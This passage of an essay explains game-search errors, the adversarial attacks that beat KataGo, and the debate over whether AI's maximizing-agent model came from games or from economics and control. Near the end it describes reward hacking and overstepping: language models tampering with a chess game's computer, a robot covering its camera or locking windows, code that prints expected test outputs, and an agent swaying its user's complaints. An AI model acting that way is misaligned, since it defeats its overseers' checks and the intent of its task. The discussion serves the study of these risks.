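When the program searches one ply further, it also chooses the opponent's reply, and that choice favors errors in the opposite direction. Suppose each of the 30 moves has 30 replies, all the resulting positions are equally good, and the errors are the same size as before. The move that minimax picks will typically look about 0.6 pawns worse than it is. Alternating between the two players' choices partly cancels the exaggeration but does not restore the true score.

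Real errors are not independent. If a program overrates bishops by half a pawn and every line keeps the same bishops on the board, the error raises all the scores equally and does not affect the choice. If only some lines keep a bishop, the program will favor those lines, and searching more positions with the same wrong value will not correct the bias. Extra search helps more with errors that vary between positions than with a wrong value applied to all of them.

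### AlphaZero averages its scores

AlphaZero handles errors differently because its search averages many scores instead of carrying one extreme score back up the tree. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the tree one position at a time:

- Starting from the present position, the program walks down the tree. At each step it favors moves that have scored well so far, moves that its neural network considers promising, and moves it has seldom tried.
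- When it reaches a new position, it adds the position to the tree and has the network estimate the result.
- It includes this estimate in the average of every position along the path.
- After many such walks, called visits, it normally plays the move it has visited most.

Suppose a move allows two replies, one worth +0.5 to the machine and the other −0.9. Minimax scores the move −0.9. If a search that averages results has visited each reply 50 times, the move's average is −0.2, which is too high against a good opponent. But the search soon visits the opponent's better reply more often. After 950 visits to that reply and 50 to the other, the average is −0.83, close to the minimax score.

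Silver and his colleagues suggested that averaging helps because errors in a neural network's estimates tend to cancel out, whereas minimax can carry the largest error to the top of the tree. If 100 scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a pawn, the error in their average has a standard deviation of a twentieth of a pawn.

In 2018 tests, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost 6. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the number of positions is not a fair measure of total computing effort. Still, the result shows that a better score and a more selective search can outweigh a thousandfold advantage in positions examined. We can't conclude from it that averaging is generally better than minimax, because AlphaZero also used a different score, and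 Stockfish later became much stronger with a neural network and a search based on alpha-beta.

### Go programs that overlook a losing position

Averaging cannot cancel an error that thousands of positions share. The clearest examples come from Go, in which players place stones on a grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program trained much as AlphaZero was, is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

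The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could consult KataGo's neural network but could not read or change the network's weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. The attacker lost even to amateurs, and its training took about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's.

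More search made KataGo harder to beat, but did not solve the problem:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 percent |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 percent |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 percent |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. With only 50 games at each of the higher settings, the difference between 82 and 72 percent could easily be chance, though the fall from 97.3 percent is less likely to be.

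The network's scores seem to be wrong for these rings as a class, so searching another thousand positions that contain the ring adds another thousand estimates with much the same error. The search can correct the mistake by reaching the capture itself, but because the scores are too optimistic, it tends not to explore the moves that lead there. By the time the capture is close enough for the search to find easily, it may be too late to save the ring.

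Another attack depended much more on KataGo not searching. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The attack won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search. When KataGo searched with eight visits, it won only 15 percent, although a version that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88 percent. A simple rule against premature passing stopped the attack completely.

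A person can carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned it from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 percent of the time. He also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. This makes it unlikely that the attacker had found only a few unusual sequences of moves. The method also worked against several other strong programs.

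KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but further training brought its win rate back up to 47 percent at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits, it won 17.5 percent of 40 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which is less tied to local patterns on the board. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

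| Defense | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91 percent |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | a larger ring | 65,536 | 56 percent |
| Nine rounds against attackers | ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42 percent |
| Nine rounds against attackers | long ring, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81 percent |
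| Nine rounds against attackers | the same long ring | 4,096 | 4 percent |
| Vision transformer | ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78 percent |

Searching further helped much more against some of these attacks than others. Giving the defender eight times as many visits almost eliminated the long-ring attack, which had required less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defender. Other attacks still won around half their games or more at 65,536 visits. A program that survives one attack by searching further may still lose to another, and its strength in ordinary games does not show how much search it needs.

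The vision transformer's losses suggest that KataGo's type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that deliberately builds these positions, so it has little chance to learn to judge them correctly. People see the different rings as minor variations on the same trick, and a beginner can learn the defense quickly. The defended programs learned to handle each ring they had trained against, but did not reliably handle new ones.

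## Did game programs give AI its model of a maximizing agent?

Go programs can fail against an unfamiliar trick even in the one game they trained for. Yet many researchers describe artificial agents in general much as Shannon described a chess program. In this description, the agent predicts a score for each possible action and takes the action with the highest score. Researchers may have taken this idea from game programs, or they may have taken it from economics, statistics and control engineering and used games as a convenient illustration.

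### What Shannon and Samuel expected to carry over

Shannon thought chess was "perhaps of no practical importance", but hoped that solving it would act as a "wedge" for other problems. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow: machines to design electrical filters, design switching circuits, route telephone calls, do symbolic mathematics, translate languages, make strategic decisions in simplified military operations, orchestrate melodies, and carry out logical deductions.

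These tasks differ from ordinary calculation because most of their solutions are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong, which makes a score useful. A machine could propose many filters, score each by how well it blocks the unwanted frequencies, and keep the best. But a filter has no opponent, so minimax has no role, and only scoring and comparing carry over from game programs. Shannon also remarked that we might be satisfied with a machine that designed good filters, even if they were not always the best possible, so his own first example did not require a maximum.

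Samuel thought learning methods like his might eventually pay for themselves in "real-life problems." When he wrote of problems of economic importance, he meant work that was worth the cost of automating, not problems in economics. He claimed only that his method of adjusting weights could be effective where a machine can search a tree of possibilities. A machine might also have to learn the rules of its task, but he thought that problem could be dealt with later.

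Both men expected their methods to be useful elsewhere, but neither described a general agent that maximizes a quantity. That idea appears in what later researchers did with their work.

### Minsky's success function

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) divided the field's problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Marvin Minsky, who helped organize the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, later recalled that the paper helped people take the field seriously.

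Minsky mostly considered "well-defined" problems, in which the machine has a systematic way to test whether a proposed solution is acceptable. His examples were proving theorems and playing games with precise rules and scoring. This definition needs only a yes-or-no test. But he also described a numerical "success function" E, which depends on several adjustable quantities. The machine has no formula for E and searches for its maximum by hill-climbing, making small changes and continuing in whatever direction raises E.

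Suppose the machine is trying to maximize E = 10 − (*x* − 3)² and starts at *x* = 0. As it raises *x* one step at a time, E goes from 1 to 6, 9 and 10, then falls back to 9. The machine returns to *x* = 3 and stops. Minsky warned that hard problems rarely look like this. Most small changes have no effect on E and a few change it a lot, so the machine wanders without learning anything. He doubted that hill-climbing or any other single mechanism could produce a general problem-solver.

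This is close to the modern picture of a maximizing machine, but Minsky did not take it from games. He compared hill-climbing to "self-optimizing" control devices and referred readers to Wiener on feedback. His account of reward came from animal psychology. A machine acts, and a trainer who can recognize success sends a signal that makes the same decisions more likely in future. In the simplest version, a reward changes the probability *p* of a choice to

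*qp* + (1 − *q*)

where *q* is between 0 and 1. If *q* is 15/16, a reward raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.53. Samuel's rule for updating his correlations has the same form, because with N = 16 each agreement moves a correlation one-sixteenth of the way to 1.

Minsky used Samuel's checkers program to show how a machine could learn without a trainer, by using the difference between its own forecasts as the signal. He thought such machines could be powerful but saw an obvious risk that their values might drift to a "non-adaptive condition." His use of the program made it part of a general theory of learning, alongside ideas from psychology and control.

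### From matchboxes to "Reward is enough"

A simpler game machine influenced later work more directly. In the early 1960s, Donald Michie built MENACE, a set of matchboxes that learned tic-tac-toe. Each box stood for a position and held colored beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose a move, added beads of the same color after a win, and removed the bead after a loss. Michie and R. A. Chambers later used a similar method to balance a pole on a moving cart. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of modern reinforcement learning, write in their textbook that this work influenced their early studies.

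Samuel also influenced AI's model of a maximizing agent, but less directly. Sutton and Barto's history says that he was apparently inspired by Shannon's suggestion that a program could improve its evaluation function. But their chapter *Applications and Case Studies* calls his checkers player "primarily of historical interest." Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that learning by reward was one of the earliest ideas in AI but remained on the field's margin until relatively recently. If the model had come straight from Samuel, it would be odd for AI researchers to neglect his kind of learning for so long.

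Games became much more important to the general theory after AlphaZero. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward. David Silver had led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton co-wrote the paper. Silver and colleagues argued that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities do not each need a separate objective, because an agent that maximizes reward in a rich enough environment would have to develop them to get much reward.

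"Reward Is Enough" uses Go as one of its examples. Earlier researchers had treated openings, local tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective. AlphaZero learned to handle all of them from a reward given only for the final result. A lecture on the paper at McGill University lists a Go program that maximizes wins next to a kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness, as if the two goals were of the same kind.

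AlphaZero is good evidence that one reward can produce many skills within a game, but weaker evidence that it can do so in a setting like a kitchen. AlphaZero also cannot be the source of the hypothesis that all goals amount to maximizing the expected total of a single number. Slides from McGill University attribute that hypothesis to Sutton in 2004, more than a decade before AlphaZero appeared.

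Some researchers also reject using a single number as the reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, favor separate rewards for separate objectives. A kitchen robot that gains one point for each plate it cleans and loses 20 for each one it breaks will break a plate whenever this lets it clean at least 21 more. A larger penalty only raises the number of extra clean plates for which the robot will break one. In Go, nobody has to weigh one objective against another, because only the result of the game counts.

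### The rival case: economics, statistics and control

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern described a rational chooser who maximizes average utility. No one had yet published a design for a computer chess program. The statistician Abraham Wald, in work that led to his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*, judged statistical methods by the average loss their mistakes would cause. One of his rules was to choose the method whose worst average loss is smallest, which is minimax with nature as the opponent.

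In the 1950s, Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way to make a series of decisions by working backward. His equation for the value of a state *s* can be written as

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

For each action *a*, the agent adds the immediate reward *r* to the average value of the states *s′* that might follow, weighted by their probabilities *p*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of the current state is the highest of these totals.

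Minimax also works backward, but it uses the value of the opponent's best reply instead of an average. With three sticks left in the game where players take one or two, minimax scores both moves as equally bad, while Bellman's equation gives taking one a higher value if the opponent plays at random.

Perhaps the best argument for the rival case is that the agent in *Reward is enough* maximizes an average over uncertain results, whereas Shannon's and Samuel's programs compared scores without averaging them. Those programs therefore could not have supplied the averaging in the model. Von Neumann and Morgenstern explained how to assign numbers that can validly be averaged, and Bellman showed how to use such averages over a series of decisions.

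Reinforcement learning also has well-documented roots in this work. Sutton and Barto's history, reproduced in *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020), traces the field to two main threads, animal learning and optimal control. Optimal control is the engineering problem of choosing inputs to a system to make it perform as well as possible by some measure. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a simple, direct approach to a version of this problem where the system's behavior is not known in advance.

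Chris Watkins, who devised Q-learning, describes a similar route in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*. Bellman had assumed that the decision-maker knew all the probabilities in the equation. Watkins started with that equation and a small animal rather than a game. He asked what would happen if the animal lived inside the problem and could discover the probabilities only by acting, one state at a time. He realized that the animal's learning could be a gradual form of dynamic programming.

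Shannon cited von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games and economic behavior for a narrow purpose, to establish that every chess position is won, drawn or lost. He also borrowed the distinction between a "pure" strategy, which always makes the same move in a position, and a "mixed" one, which uses chance. The numbers in his formula came from chess books and his own estimates, not from von Neumann and Morgenstern's account of how a person's preferences determine a utility.

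Wiener went further and wrote that von Neumann's theory bears "no very close relation" to the theory by which game-playing machines operate. He thought von Neumann's theory was valid for tic-tac-toe, where a player can consider every possibility. In checkers, chess or war, players have to rely on incomplete judgments, and assuming a perfect opponent may not even be wise. Wiener's example was Admiral Nelson, who attacked boldly because he knew the continental navies had less experience than his own. If Nelson had planned for the best possible enemy, he might have fought a long, indecisive campaign.

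Wiener was right that a rough score is not an exact solution. But he overstated the difference, since Shannon's program still assumed that the opponent would choose the reply that was worst for the machine. His objection is also about how to solve a game, not about the theory of utility. And we can't completely separate games from economics, because von Neumann's first paper on game theory, in 1928, was about parlor games. Games had therefore helped shape the economic theory before anyone programmed a computer to play them.

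### Chess as AI's fruit fly

Chess could have had a large influence on AI without being the source of AI's model of how an agent chooses. In 1965, the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod justified spending expensive computer time on chess by calling it the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) asked what AI had gained and lost by using chess as its experimental organism. Fruit flies suited the study of how traits pass between generations, and embryology received less attention.

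Chess suited researchers partly because its players already had a notation for recording moves, a large stock of published games, a rating system and regular tournaments. A researcher could show every year that a program had improved, while people working on language or deduction had no comparable measure. Minimax was also easy to program and modify. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes, and his Microchess became the first software package for microcomputers to sell more than 50,000 copies.

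Ensmenger argues that this success drew AI toward deep search and away from other problems. The resulting programs won tournaments, but they produced little theory and their methods had limited use elsewhere. This weakens the claim that AI's general model came from chess, since methods that hardly transferred are an unlikely source for a theory of all agents. But Ensmenger was criticizing deep minimax search, and the simpler idea of choosing by score could have spread without it.

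John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, made a similar complaint from inside the field. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He thought chess programs no longer had abilities that harder problems require. One is dividing a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and analyzing them somewhat separately. People do this, so they would play almost as well on a board 32 squares wide, while a program that always considered the whole board could not search deeply. He wanted tournaments to limit computing power severely, so that programs could win only through better ideas.

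McCarthy also mentioned Barbara Liskov's finding that, for certain endings, chess books teach the reader to tell whether one position is an improvement on another, rather than really giving a procedure for winning. Such comparisons need no numbers. Minsky had made the related point in 1961 that if a machine can consistently tell which of two results is better, we can ask it to do the best it can in the time available. A machine may therefore learn from chess to seek improvement without learning to maximize a quantity.

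Both complaints predate the success of learning programs in Go and chess. Ensmenger wrote when the best Go programs still played like advanced amateurs, and he reported hopes that Go would lead to more general methods. It did, to some extent, since AlphaZero used one learning method for three games. Kasparov took AlphaZero as a sign that chess still had a role as "a laboratory of cognition." The Computer History Museum traces the appeal of such games to a philosophical tradition, inherited by AI's pioneers, that ranked logic and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social abilities. On this account, they chose chess because of what they already believed about intelligence.

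### What would settle the question of descent

Chess is popular enough in AI to appear on the covers of well-known textbooks, as Ensmenger points out, but the passages inside that define an agent are better evidence of where the idea came from. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, introduces rational agents with a vacuum cleaner and an automated taxi. Russell and Norvig write that economics and operations research contributed much to the idea of a rational agent, although AI developed separately for many years. Even their chapter on games uses the economists' word "utility" for the number assigned to a game's outcome.

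One textbook, first published in 1995, cannot show what researchers thought in 1965. A better test would be to find the first passage in each of the main AI textbooks from the 1960s onward that describes machines in general as maximizing a number. If games were the source, the early passages should use game examples and cite Shannon or Samuel, with references to utility theory appearing later. If economics and control were the source, the general description should appear only when textbooks begin to cite von Neumann and Morgenstern or Bellman.

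Citations in research papers could provide a second check. Reinforcement learning papers from about 1975 to 1995 would be the most informative, and the check would need to record why they cite each source. A paper that cites Samuel for learning from successive forecasts and Bellman for the quantity to maximize would support a mixed account. That seems the most likely result, given what Sutton, Barto and Watkins say about their own work.

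Influence that spread through conversation may not appear in citations. Bellman, Newell and Shaw all worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, so Bellman could have heard about chess programs without citing them. Sutton and Barto raise the possibility that Shannon's ideas influenced Bellman, but they know of no evidence for it. Letters and internal RAND reports would be more useful than a count of references.

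### What carries over, and what only a game provides

Whatever its origin, the general model matches a chess program closely:

| Chess program | General agent | What changes outside a game |
|---|---|---|
| Position | State | The agent may see only part of it |
| Move | Action | Nobody provides a list of legal actions |
| Opponent's reply | Response of the surroundings | Chance and other people replace a single opponent |
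| Score | Value | It forecasts total reward over time |
| Checkmate | Reward | Somebody has to decide what earns it |

This comparison leaves out much of the kitchen robot's problem. A chess program can work out exactly what the board will look like after any move, but the robot can't be sure that a wet plate won't slip. It has to learn what its actions do, and it breaks some plates in the process.

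Chess players agree on what counts as checkmate, but there is no agreed definition of a clean kitchen. The designer of a cleaning robot might therefore install a camera and subtract a point for each crumb the camera detects. This gives the robot a precise goal, but the goal is the designer's substitute for a clean kitchen.

A chess game ends and its result counts once, but kitchen work continues indefinitely, so the robot's total reward could grow without limit. Engineers often prevent this by discounting later rewards, which is the purpose of γ in Bellman's equation. If γ is 0.9 per minute, a reward of 1 every minute forever is worth 10 in total, and a reward of 20 in ten minutes is worth about 7 now. Samuel's small deduction for each ply made his program finish won games, but a discount this steep makes the robot prefer a reward of 8 now to one of 20 in ten minutes.

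Chess moves also have no consequences that matter after the game. If the robot throws tonight's dinner away before anyone can drop crumbs, the camera records a good result even though nobody gets to eat. No legal chess move can change the definition of checkmate, but the robot could hang a towel over the camera. That would take a few seconds and keep the count at zero, while cleaning up 40 crumbs might take ten minutes. A chess player that can reach the computer running the game can tamper with it too, as language models did in the experiment.

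### A thermostat and a maximizer

A maximizing agent is only one possible model of a machine with a goal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on when the room is colder than that and off when the room reaches 20 degrees. It then does nothing until the temperature falls.

A thermostat makes no forecasts and stops heating once the room is warm enough, but a machine that always picks the action with the highest expected score may never stop acting. If its score is the temperature, it leaves the heater on. If it instead scores 1 when the room stays at 20 degrees for the next hour and 0 when it doesn't, it turns the heater off at the right time but may still act after that. Suppose it forecasts a 99 percent chance of success and could raise this to 99.9 percent by locking the windows. Locking them would raise its expected score from 0.99 to 0.999, so it locks them.

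The difference depends on what the machine can do. A maximizer that can only switch a heater on or off can't lock the windows, just as a chess program can only make chess moves. A penalty for acting also helps. A penalty of 0.01 for locking the windows would outweigh the gain of 0.009. But the designer then has to set a suitable penalty for every action, including those nobody has thought of. Satisficing avoids some of this work only if the machine can reach the required level and then stop.

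In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby modeled the brain as something closer to a thermostat. His machines kept certain quantities within limits and rearranged themselves when a disturbance pushed one too far. Minsky thought Ashby's "ultrastability" amounted to little more than searching until something stops the search. According to *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, an introduction to Minsky's paper, the Dartmouth meeting had distinguished AI from several related efforts.

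In an interview in Communications of the ACM, Sutton and Barto also favored maximizing over homeostasis, which keeps things the same. They associated intelligence with improving and optimizing, and Barto recalled Minsky's remark that homeostatic systems are very good at doing nothing. Their early work grew out of the ideas of Harry Klopf, who argued in 1972 that nerve cells seek to maximize something like pleasure. The decision to build maximizers therefore came partly from a theory of the brain, which is further evidence against a purely game-based origin.

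### Russell's criticism of the standard model

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell called the usual approach to AI the "standard model": people build a machine that optimizes and give it a fixed objective. He found the same approach in control theory, where the objective is to minimize a cost, in statistics, where it is to minimize a loss, and in economics, where it is to maximize utility or profit. On his account, the model is common to several fields rather than something AI took from chess.

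Stuart Russell thinks that giving a machine a fixed objective to maximize works well in games. In the 2020 edition of their textbook, he and Peter Norvig explain that chess comes with its objective built in, whereas the designer of a self-driving car has to balance safety against progress and passenger comfort. They add that even "win at chess" would be a dangerous objective for a machine that could act beyond the board, because it might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power.

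Russell's alternative is a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to the owner, and the owner knows which. Acting without asking is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = +1 on average. If the machine asks first, the owner permits the action only when it is worth +6, so asking is worth 0.5 × 6 = +3 on average. A machine that is certain the action is worth +6 gains nothing by asking. Uncertainty therefore gives the machine a reason to let people correct it, which a chess program lacks because its code specifies exactly what counts as a win.

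The argument assumes that the owner judges correctly and that asking takes little effort. Russell's machine still takes the option with the highest expected value, as in the standard model, and drops only the fixed objective. Russell criticizes the assumption that somebody can write the goal down completely, which is true of games and of very little else.

### Checked answers and the "era of experience"

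Gams writes in *2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award* that reinforcement learning has moved to the center of AI, most visibly through the training of large language models. Some of this training uses tasks that resemble games in the ways that matter for scoring.

One example is R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper of January 2025. DeepSeek trained it on problems with answers that a computer could check, such as mathematics problems with a definite result and programs that had to pass tests. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the training procedure compared their rewards. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct, and that each correct answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an adjusted score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets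 about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely. On a mathematics competition for high-school students, the share of the model's first answers that were correct rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

Like a game, a mathematics problem has an agreed result, an end and almost no side effects. DeepSeek also used fixed rules to score answers, to avoid relying on a second neural network that the model might learn to fool. Tests of computer programs are less secure, because a program can pass by printing the expected outputs without solving the problem. The method's success shows that training by reward can work outside games, though mainly on tasks that already have some of a game's advantages.

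In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI cannot surpass people by imitating human writing alone, and that agents should learn from the results of their own actions over long periods. They acknowledge that programs such as AlphaZero worked on closed problems with precisely defined rewards and did not extend to open-ended ones. They propose taking rewards from measurements of the world. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit might base its reward on a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and adjust the combination when the person is dissatisfied.

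The person's complaints can correct a bad combination, so this reward is less rigid than the objective in Russell's standard model. But the correction works only if the person notices the problem and the agent doesn't learn to influence the complaints. A chess program can't gain by influencing its opponent's opinion of the game, because that opinion doesn't affect the result.

Language models trained in this way also differ from Shannon's program, which always played the move with the highest score. A language model normally produces its answer piece by piece, using probabilities adjusted during training, and need not calculate the reward. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but this alone does not show that the finished model pursues a high score.
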